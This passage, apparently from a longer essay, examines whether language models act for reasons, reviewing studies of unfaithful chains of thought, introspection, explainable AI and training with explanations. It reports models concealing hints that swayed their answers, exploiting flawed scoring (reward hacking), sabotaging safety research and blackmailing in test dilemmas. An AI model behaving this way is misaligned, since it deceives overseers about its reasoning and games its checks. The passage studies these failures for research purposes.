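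The emergency is the most useful case for an intervention. Researchers could isolate the candidate state there and copy it into a conversation about a harmless public fact. If the state represents a consideration against telling, it should make the assistant more reluctant to share that fact, even though the assistant did tell in the emergency. If it represents only the decision to tell, it would make the assistant less reluctant or have no effect.

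If researchers gradually weakened the state, the assistant should also become willing to disclose for less and less serious needs, perhaps first to answer a doctor's routine question and later to satisfy an employer's curiosity. Strengthening the state should make the assistant less likely to disclose in any way, including by dropping hints, forwarding a file or putting "hospital" in a shared calendar. It should not stop the assistant from discussing unrelated topics such as the weather. If the conversation contains one confided fact and one public fact, the state should lead the assistant to withhold only the confided one.

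If a network represents a consideration as a reason, it should also be able to use that consideration in ways it wasn't trained to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that language models have a privileged set of representations that they can use in flexible reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. If these included a representation that something was told in confidence, the assistant might use it to plan a meeting so that the subject never comes up, or to warn a colleague that a draft reveals too much. If training had only taught the assistant to refuse requests for confidential information, we would have little reason to expect it to do either.

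Researchers might find all these effects but no separate state with the content "this counts against telling". The assistant could still be treating the confidence as a reason, because the confidence may count against telling through the way its representation combines with those of the request, the release and the emergency. Experimenters would then alter the representation of the confidence itself and look for the same effects. A system could also have the separate state without being guided by it, as Carroll's tortoise illustrates.

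Philosophers who side with Korsgaard will still ask whether the assistant recognises the confidence as a reason. If they mean something beyond these effects, they need to say what else an experimenter could look for, in a network or in a person.

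## The reasons a model states and the causes of its answer

People usually find out why someone did something by asking, and a language model will answer such questions too. If the employer asks the office assistant why it won't discuss a diagnosis, it may say that the employee told it in confidence, which would be a good reason to refuse. But if the assistant refuses whenever a question contains medical words, its explanation is not *faithful*, because it doesn't give the cause of the refusal. "I refused because your question contained medical words" would be faithful, even though it would be a poor justification for refusing.

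No explanation names every cause, so researchers usually add a factor that they can show changes the answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

### Hints that models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early experiments in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or told them that the user suspected a particular answer. The models often chose the answer the prompt favored and argued for it step by step. For example, a model normally judged "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" to be a plausible sentence, because shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With a biased prompt, it argued that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf, and called the sentence implausible. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations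 of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that, unlike those models, had been trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw, but in most of the tasks their chains mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

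In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the chain relied on the hint. It did in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 70%. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% and had little to do with their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, far above Chen's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

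How often the chains openly relied on a hint varied with the hint. The rate was 79% for an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, 54% for the professor's opinion, and 36% for the model's own earlier answer. The figure for the professor depends heavily on how open reliance is measured. It rose to 97% with a method that counted any chain containing certain phrases about the professor. Many chains apparently mentioned him but then argued for the answer as if his opinion had made no difference.

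The low figure for earlier answers may be partly an artefact, because a model that is unsure of an answer might switch after any change in the wording. There were 650 switches in 5,976 runs with this hint. If an irrelevant sentence would have produced 120 of them, there was no influence to report in those cases, and the reporting rate for the other 530 would be about 44%.

Models leave much more out of their final answers than out of their chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 hint-influenced responses for words that referred to the hint. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55% of responses, in both the chain and the answer in 32%, and in neither in 12%. Someone who sees only the answer may therefore get an unfaithful explanation even when the chain contains a better one.

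### People who explain choices they didn't make

People also misreport why they chose something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it. In several experiments, outsiders who only read about the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants gave.

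In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice with the photograph in front of them. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

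When people explain a choice they never made, they cannot be reporting what caused it. But the volunteers had also made a real choice, perhaps for a reason, such as a friendly smile. Davidson's poisoner also acted for a reason, though not the one he sincerely gave.

The same applies to a model that leaves a hint out of its explanation. If a professor who knows the subject favours an answer, that is a normative reason to accept it. A model that follows the professor and then offers an argument from chemistry may have responded to a good reason and failed to name it. This is harder to say about Turpin's pattern of (A)s, which is some reason to expect (A) in the answer key but has no bearing on whether the sentence about Rooney makes sense.

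An unfaithful report therefore weakens the evidence that the stated reason caused the answer, but it is not evidence that no reason did. The employer could learn more by asking about a diagnosis that is already public. If the assistant still refuses, and now explains that health information is sensitive, it probably finds a justification for whatever it has refused.

Even a confabulated explanation requires some competence. The shoppers knew that a better knit is a reason to choose a pair of stockings and that its place on the table is not, even though the knit had not influenced their choice. A model that cites confidentiality to justify a refusal may have the same ability to recognise reasons, or it may have learned only which justifications usually follow refusals. In either case, showing that the model treated confidentiality as a reason for this particular refusal also requires showing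 that confidentiality made a difference to it.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's features represented the sum as about 92. Others represented the final digits, 6 and 9, and that the sum therefore had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens.

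The model learned to add because correct sums reduced its errors in training, and it learned to explain addition from texts by people who carry the 1. This training does not require the explanation to match the method. Still, the features that produced 95 carried information that supports that answer, so the model's explanation misdescribed a sensible process.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests a test for whether a model has any special access to its own workings. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models in 2025 whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched another model's.

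Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can report their reasons. They fine-tuned two models to choose between things like flats and loans according to randomly generated weights, which set, for example, how much natural light mattered relative to quiet. The models were never told the weights, but they could report fairly accurately how much each feature counted in their choices, and practice at reporting made them more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from what people usually want in a flat.

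In 2025, Jack Lindsey tested introspection more directly by steering models with a direction for some concept, such as bread, and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model noticed and named the concept only about a fifth of the time, even with well-chosen settings. But the production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026).

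He also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He inserted an irrelevant word into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's activity before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Whether the model accepted a word apparently depended on a trace of its earlier activity, and not only on how well the word fitted the conversation.

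Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. It must also come from a representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The last condition is the hardest to test. Adding a direction for "bread" to the model's activations makes the word more likely in almost any sentence, so the model could give the right report without detecting anything. Researchers call this causal bypassing (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

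Experiments in 2026 support a limited ability to introspect. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can notice that something is unusual but often make up what it is, which suggests that noticing a disturbance and identifying it use different mechanisms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same while altering internal states at different positions, and found that the models' reports followed the alterations. It concludes that models process information about their internal state before they answer, as Lindsey's last condition requires. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

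None of this settles whether the assistant can say why it refused, because noticing a foreign pattern in one's activity is easier than knowing which of many ordinary patterns led to an answer. Plunkett's result is more encouraging on that point, but it concerns choices with only a few features, which are much simpler than a conversation about a colleague.

### Chains of thought that do some of the work

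An explanation a model gives after its answer can at best report what caused the answer. A chain of thought can be one of the causes, because it comes before the answer and the model processes it again as it produces each later word.

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task, and replaced the chain with an ellipsis or changed it to include a mistake that implied the opposite answer. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the chain. The paper found that models' reasoning on its tasks was often post hoc in this sense.

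A chain of thought can also affect an answer that the model could have reached without it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), two versions of a model solved arithmetic problems with 98% and 99% accuracy when they had to answer immediately, yet written reasoning supplied by the researchers still clearly affected their answers.

A reasoning step may have mattered even if deleting it changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed or altered single steps and found that models could often recover the answer from the remaining steps, because reasoning chains repeat information. A model may also restate the deleted step in its next sentence.

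Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore recommend resampling. They have the model continue many times from the point just before a sentence, rather than editing the sentence by hand, and compare the outcomes when its content does and doesn't appear. If 60 of 100 continuations with the thought "she told me this in confidence" ended in refusal, and 20 of 100 without it did, the thought would raise the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points. Hand-made edits had smaller and less stable effects in their decision-making tasks. In blackmail tests like the one described earlier, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed, although a reader would naturally take them to be its motive.

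Even when a model's chain of thought determines its answer, it can omit what led the model to write those steps. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and mentioned that a user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Its internal activity indicated that it had found the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain of thought led to that one instead. On a problem the model could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and gave the same result regardless of what they suggested.

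In the cosine problem, the answer followed from the chain, so deleting the 0.8 might well have changed the answer, but it would not have revealed that the 0.8 came from the user. Macar and colleagues similarly found that hints a chain never mentioned still influenced it, a little at a time. The influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint, because the text already written made the hinted answer more likely.

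Some chains of thought don't explain the model's answer because they would have fitted the opposite answer equally well. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the chains a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. On average, these chains were 96% as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its conclusion. Similarity measures can miss a small but decisive difference, such as an added "not". But if the text really is the same, it can't explain why the model gave one answer and not the other.

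### Whether an explanation of a machine can give its reasons

Philosophers were arguing about machines' reasons before chatbots could generate reasons for their answers. Their examples were classifiers that approve loans or rank job applicants without producing an explanation. Researchers in explainable AI build separate tools to explain such systems, and philosophers disagree about whether these tools can reveal the system's reasons.

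Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that trained neural networks can represent the reasons for what they do, in the sense that matters for judging a decision. He relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, we predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Similarly, suppose we attribute to a parole system the belief that prisoners over 21 with very serious offences are high-risk. If this lets us predict its scores, Zerilli thinks we may call it the system's belief, whatever is going on inside. We explain human decisions this way without scanning anyone's brain, so he sees no general reason to demand more of machines.

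Being able to predict a system's outputs from a given reason is only weak evidence that the system acted on that reason. Zerilli mentions a risk tool that used up to 137 variables, but whose scores researchers could largely predict from a person's age and number of previous convictions. The tool might still have based its scores on other variables that correlate with those two. An assistant that relies on medical words raises the same problem. Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to deceive, which is not safe to assume about current language models.

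In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want reason explanations to help people make responsible decisions when they use AI systems. Suppose a hiring system ranks April low, but Herbert, the manager who has to decide, thinks she is among the best candidates. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether the ranking reflects something he missed or a bias, so he can't responsibly follow or overrule it. He needs to know whether his assessment differs from the system's on the facts, such as her experience, or on how those facts bear on hiring her.

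In one version, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the credit she would get for a Yale degree, as a separate reason against hiring her, or as both. If Herbert is told only that she would have ranked higher without the bribe, he can't tell which. A reason explanation would tell him, provided that the system treats the bribe in one of these ways, and this is an advantage over many other kinds of explanation.

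Baum and colleagues define a system's motivating reasons as information that plays a certain role in producing its output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Because the system's inner workings may be too complex to follow, they suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar cases, and using it to identify the reasons.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object in *Justifiability and AI* that such explanations are rationalisations. LIME, a well-known method, explains a decision by fitting a simple weighted sum to the system's behaviour near that case, and the sum may not match the system's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a lender's system scores applicants by multiplying their income, in units of £10,000, by their years in their current job. Steve has an income of 2 and 5 years in his job, while Stacey has an income of 5 and 2 years in hers, so both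 score 10. One more unit of income would add 5 to Steve's score but 2 to Stacey's, and one more year would add 2 to Steve's but 5 to Stacey's. LIME would therefore rank income as the most important factor for Steve and time in the job as the most important for Stacey, although the system applies the same rule to both.

The main problem is that the weighted sum describes a calculation the system never performed. Steve can use it to learn what would change his score, but it doesn't show that the system represented his income as counting against him. The difference between the two explanations matters less, since how much a consideration counts often depends on the rest of the situation.

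*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) argues that attributing reasons to black-box models fails on both main families of theory. On causal and dispositional theories, it is unclear how a model's states could amount to regarding something as favouring a decision. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to explain accurately, if asked, why that consideration was a reason, and the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff denies that black-box models and the tools that explain them meet these conditions, and recommends calling the explanations causal.

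Zerilli could accept much of this, because he claims only that something in the system plays the role of a belief. The objection is a bigger problem for Baum and colleagues, because Herbert needs to know what the system actually counted against April. If the explanation only fits the system's behaviour, he may end up arguing against a simplified model of the system.

### Justification without motives

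Babic and colleagues propose that we ask only for normative reasons for a machine's decisions and stop looking for its motivating ones. On their view, we may trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and not what may really have moved her. Doctors similarly prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. Understanding how a system decides is also not enough to make us trust it. We would trust an otherwise fair system for allocating organs less if we knew that it penalised patients who drove red sports cars.

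The main example is Tom, a patient who is low on a waiting list for a kidney. He should hear why it is right to put others ahead of him, for instance because they need the kidney more or would benefit more from it. People have to give this justification and defend it with moral argument, and it does not depend on whether the system represented anybody's need.

This is enough for some purposes, but we sometimes object to a decision because of its motive. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a court would care if the judge had taken a bribe. If a system rejected April because she is Black, she has a complaint even if another candidate was better qualified. We also have to establish justifiability, like tracking, for each range of cases, since we can infer little from one justified refusal about what the assistant will do with a different secret.

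### When the system answers for itself

Graff's argument is about systems that cannot answer questions. A language model can say why it refused, why keeping a confidence matters and what would have changed its answer. This removes one obstacle only if its answers are accurate, and the experiments with hints show that they often aren't. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would also fail a requirement of perfect accuracy. It is more reasonable to require that the answers be reliable over some range of decisions, and experimenters can measure that reliability.

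It is also not obvious that language models lack recognisable concerns. If an assistant withholds a secret, avoids hinting at it and warns a colleague whose draft reveals it, the assistant behaves as if it cared about the confidence. On an interpretative theory, this pattern gives us much of what we need to make sense of a decision. On causal and dispositional theories, what matters is whether a state in the network counts against disclosure in the ways described earlier. Graff's doubt about that is still reasonable, but it should be tested by experiment and is no longer a reason to rule out the attribution in advance.

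The argument does carry over when the system that explains is not the one that decides. If a bank used a chatbot to answer customers' questions about its credit scorer's decisions, the chatbot's reasons would not be the scorer's, however well it answered. A single language model could be similarly divided, with one part of its processing producing a refusal and another producing a plausible defence of it. To test for this, experimenters could borrow the method of choice blindness studies, replacing some of the model's decisions with the opposite ones and asking it to explain them. If it defended the substitutes as readily as its own decisions, its explanations would not depend on how it had decided.

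People also tend to regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they give, according to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, which rejects the claim that human decisions are just as opaque as machines'. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience is under pressure to apply the same standard to the next one, even if the explanation was not quite true when she gave it. Explanations from tools like LIME have no such effect on the system they explain.

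The reason a language model states for an answer stays in the conversation, where it can influence later answers just as a chain of thought does. To test this, experimenters could ask one copy of the assistant to explain a refusal, leave another copy unasked, and then tell both about a job application in confidence. If the first copy kept the application secret more often, its explanation would be a cause of its later behavior. The effect would end with the conversation unless the company kept a record of it or trained the model on it.

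## Training the same response with different reasons

Parents can keep a child away from a hot stove by scolding her whenever she reaches for it, or by explaining that it will burn her. Both methods may work equally well for the stove. But a child who understands the explanation will also be careful with an iron, and she won't be afraid to wipe the stove when it is cold.

Philosophers of education use this difference to separate educating from conditioning. Israel Scheffler argued in 1960 that teaching, unlike other ways of getting people to behave as one wants, involves letting pupils ask for reasons and judge them for themselves. In *The feedback box*, Hugo (2026) sets out similar criteria from Scheffler's contemporary R. S. Peters. A learner must be conscious of something she is trying to master, and must come to grasp the "reason why" as well as perform correctly. By these criteria, Edward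 Thorndike did not educate the cats he shut in crates in 1898. A cat thrashed about until it pulled, by chance, a string that opened the door, and over repeated trials it pulled the string sooner. The food outside rewarded the cat but did not show it why the string worked.

Hugo thinks that neural networks learn in the same way, because the training algorithm only changes weights to improve a score. That is true of the algorithm, but the text a language model trains on can include an explanation of the response. If training only attaches responses to stimuli, we might expect the explanation not to affect how the model behaves in other situations. Researchers have tested this by training models on the same response with different explanations.

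### Insecure code for a class

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. On one set of such questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

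A comparison model was trained on essentially the same code, but in these requests the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. This model gave no malicious answers to the same questions. The reason for the response therefore made a large difference to what the model learned from it, contrary to the simple prediction.

The model may not have understood the teacher's reason, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the classroom examples still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original ones. Someone who had learned that flawed code is useful for teaching security would write secure code for everybody else. The reason stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but the models kept writing insecure code outside the situation that justified it.

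Tan and colleagues also added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompt and asked unrelated questions. The classroom-trained models then gave malicious answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model given the same sentence did not. Mentioning a class thus triggered some malicious answers, even though the class had been an innocent reason for writing the code during training.

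### Why a confession works as well as an excuse

Tan and colleagues were studying a more general technique called inoculation prompting. When they fine-tune a model on examples that show an unwanted trait, they add an instruction to show that trait, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to capitalise, it answered in Spanish with normal letters.

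They then applied the technique to three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, and another reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The third expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misbehaviour on other subjects.

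This instruction implies that the assistant wrote the insecure code out of malice, whereas the teacher's request gives it a good reason to write the code. Both stop the misbehaviour from spreading, so the effect can't depend on whether the response was justified.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. The training error (the negative logarithm of this probability) is 2.30 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. If the model is choosing between two answers, each correction is proportional to one minus the probability, a quantity that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 with the instruction. Training with the instruction therefore puts much less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

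This closely resembles blocking. Kamin's rats learned little about a light that came on with a noise, because the noise already led them to expect the shock. Here the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish, so training changes its general habits little. Nothing leads it to predict capital letters, so it learns to use them everywhere. A conditioned system can therefore be sensitive to the explanation accompanying a response if the explanation changes how predictable the response is. To show that a model has learned more than this, an experiment must find an effect that depends on what the explanation justifies.

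The instruction's meaning affected whether it prevented emergent misalignment. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented it, whereas a similar one that only mentioned users asking for code did not. In a different experiment, Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding a statement that the model loves owls to the training examples prevented this increase, and so did a statement that it hates owls. A statement that it loves birds did not, so the effect seems to have depended on the word "owl" rather than on the statement's meaning.

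Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently developed the same technique with small open-weight models, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). When training on code that passed a test by cheating, for example, they asked for code that "should only work on the provided test case". Such a request makes cheating what the user wants without giving a reason to want it.

### A belief that did not protect the model

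Those experiments trained models to imitate written responses, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that emergent misalignment also occurs when models discover bad behaviour for themselves. They trained models on programming tasks with scoring flaws, and the models that learned to exploit the flaws also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though they still exploited the flaws almost every time.

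In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a model could be given this reassurance in advance, as a belief. They used Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code. As in the earlier study, learning to cheat made the model more misaligned, but telling it that cheating counted as "aligned behavior in this case" kept its scores close to those of models that never cheated.

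They then trained another copy on about 56,000 machine-written documents before it attempted the problems. The documents described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked, defended it in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

But when this copy learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had received no reassurance. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment, on which a higher score is worse. The four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without documents or reassurance scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the chance that all four runs with the documents would score higher than the other five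 by luck is 1 in 126.

If cheating makes a model misaligned because the model concludes that it is doing wrong, a sincere belief that cheating is fine should have prevented the misalignment. Either the model did not hold that belief, or the misalignment doesn't depend on what it believes. Perruchet's volunteers showed a similar mismatch between belief and response, blinking more when they thought a puff of air was less likely.

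Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because ordinary training text had already given the model a strong association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. They tested this by training the model on 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. The original model did not associate reward hacking with consequentialism. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist justifications much more often. They also cite a study by Chloe Li and colleagues, who trained models on documents that linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training the models to prefer those cheeses then moved them towards those values.

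So documents can determine what a model learns from later training, even when the connection they describe doesn't justify anything. Liking cheese, for example, is not a reason to admire America. These results show that a model can use a connection it has read about, but not that it can tell whether the connection justifies anything.

There are reasons to be cautious about the failure with reward hacking. Jose and Stastny tested one model on one set of problems, with far less text than a company would use. Their documents also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one measure before it had learned to cheat. Satvik Golechha and colleagues tried to repeat the earlier finding on other models and found no measurable benefit even from reassurance in the prompt.

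### Teaching Claude Why

The best evidence that explanations improve training comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average, and they tried to train it to stop.

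The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and resisted. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, be open about uncertainty and avoid deception, and they removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both the old and new examples, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain why, for instance that altering performance data would be falsifying records. Training on the best set of new examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers made all the sets the same size.

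Training worked better with an even less similar set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the rate fell to about 1%, which had taken about 85 million tokens of examples of the assistant resisting temptation. The model also behaved better on a broader set of tests. These results depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%.

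These results count strongly against the idea that a model learns only which action to take. In the advice examples, the assistant took no action of the kind tested, but the training changed its own behaviour in situations that offered a temptation. Peters would expect something like this from education, since he thought what people learn should shape their judgement and outlook.

They are weaker evidence that the model learned from the *reasons*. An assistant that explains its ethical obligations also sounds more conscientious, and the model may have learned to be like such an assistant in general. Training examples can also have effects that nobody can see by reading them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on another model's responses and that blackmailed in one of these fictional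 dilemmas. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different model's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the text were responsible.

Kutasov and colleagues could also have trained a model on the same refusals with equally long and thoughtful explanations that appealed only to self-interest, such as the likelihood of being caught. We would expect that model, like Kant's prudent shopkeeper, to misbehave when it is confident that nobody will find out. If it behaved just as well in those cases as a model trained on ethical explanations, the content of the explanations would have made little difference.

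One result from the study fits the idea that surprise determines how much a model learns. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on very well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour by more when the responses were preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals. This is inoculation in reverse. The instruction is not a reason to behave well, but it makes good behaviour less expected, so the model has more to learn from the responses.

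### Documents that give models reasons

Anthropic also trains its models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had not simply memorised it.

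The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make biological weapons, and explains that they are absolute because a model that reconsidered them whenever it met a clever argument would be easier to manipulate. This is a reason not to weigh reasons in certain cases, much as a recovering alcoholic may decide not to consider the merits of each drink.

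OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of this. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why these principles matter. This reason for following instructions implies exceptions that a bare rule to follow them would not. If someone tells an assistant to delete the old drafts and the folder also contains the only final version, the instruction is a poor sign of what she values with regard to that file.

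Models may not learn to apply such explanations. Lindsey wrote in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether a model was trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs.

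Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived further training, so the results depend on the method. They also say that their tests cover a limited range of misbehaviour, and they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. Lindsey's assessment is consistent with this. A model can learn from explanations how to behave in dilemmas about blackmail and still not apply the same principles when, for example, a security restriction prevents it from finishing a task.

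### A reason or a character

The model in these experiments may take in the reason and apply it to new situations. Alternatively, the explanation may be one more stimulus that makes the model more likely to adopt a character it learned from the people and machines in its training text.

Anthropic calls the second idea the persona selection model. If a model is trained on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without a warning, it becomes more likely to act like the sort of assistant that would do this, and such an assistant is probably malicious in other ways. If the user needs the code for a class they are teaching, a helpful assistant would give the same response. *A Case for Model Persona Research* suggests that the same process could explain the otherwise puzzling finding that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking recorder solos, makes some models malicious.

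The idea also fits two other findings by Kutasov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong. After training on the constitution, models answered differently depending on whether researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think".

But learning a character can include learning a reason. People sometimes become more honest by admiring an honest friend, and in doing so they may become sensitive to the reasons she cares about. If training selects a character that keeps confidences because people have confided in it, a competence theorist could say that the model has acquired the ability to respond to that reason. Training might instead select a generally cautious character that refuses to discuss even a diagnosis everyone knows about.

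To find out which it is, researchers could change the facts so that the reason no longer applies. Suppose a company trains two copies of its office assistant on the same refusals to reveal staff salaries. The first copy learns from explanations that the company is negotiating pay with a union, and that leaked figures would weaken its position. The second learns from explanations that staff regard their pay as private. The company then removes the explanations and tests both copies in situations that the training never mentioned:

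| New situation | If the reason was the negotiations | If the reason was privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiations have ended | Tell | Withhold |
| They continue, but an employee is happy for people to know her salary | Withhold | Tell |
| They continue, and someone asks how much the company has set aside for raises | Withhold | Tell |

If the explanations only selected a character, we would expect each copy to be similarly guarded in all three situations. A character might account for part of the pattern, since a considerate assistant would probably respect an employee's wish to share her salary. But it would be much harder to explain in this way why the first copy became willing to reveal salaries when the negotiations ended, because a shrewd company negotiator would still be shrewd after a deal.

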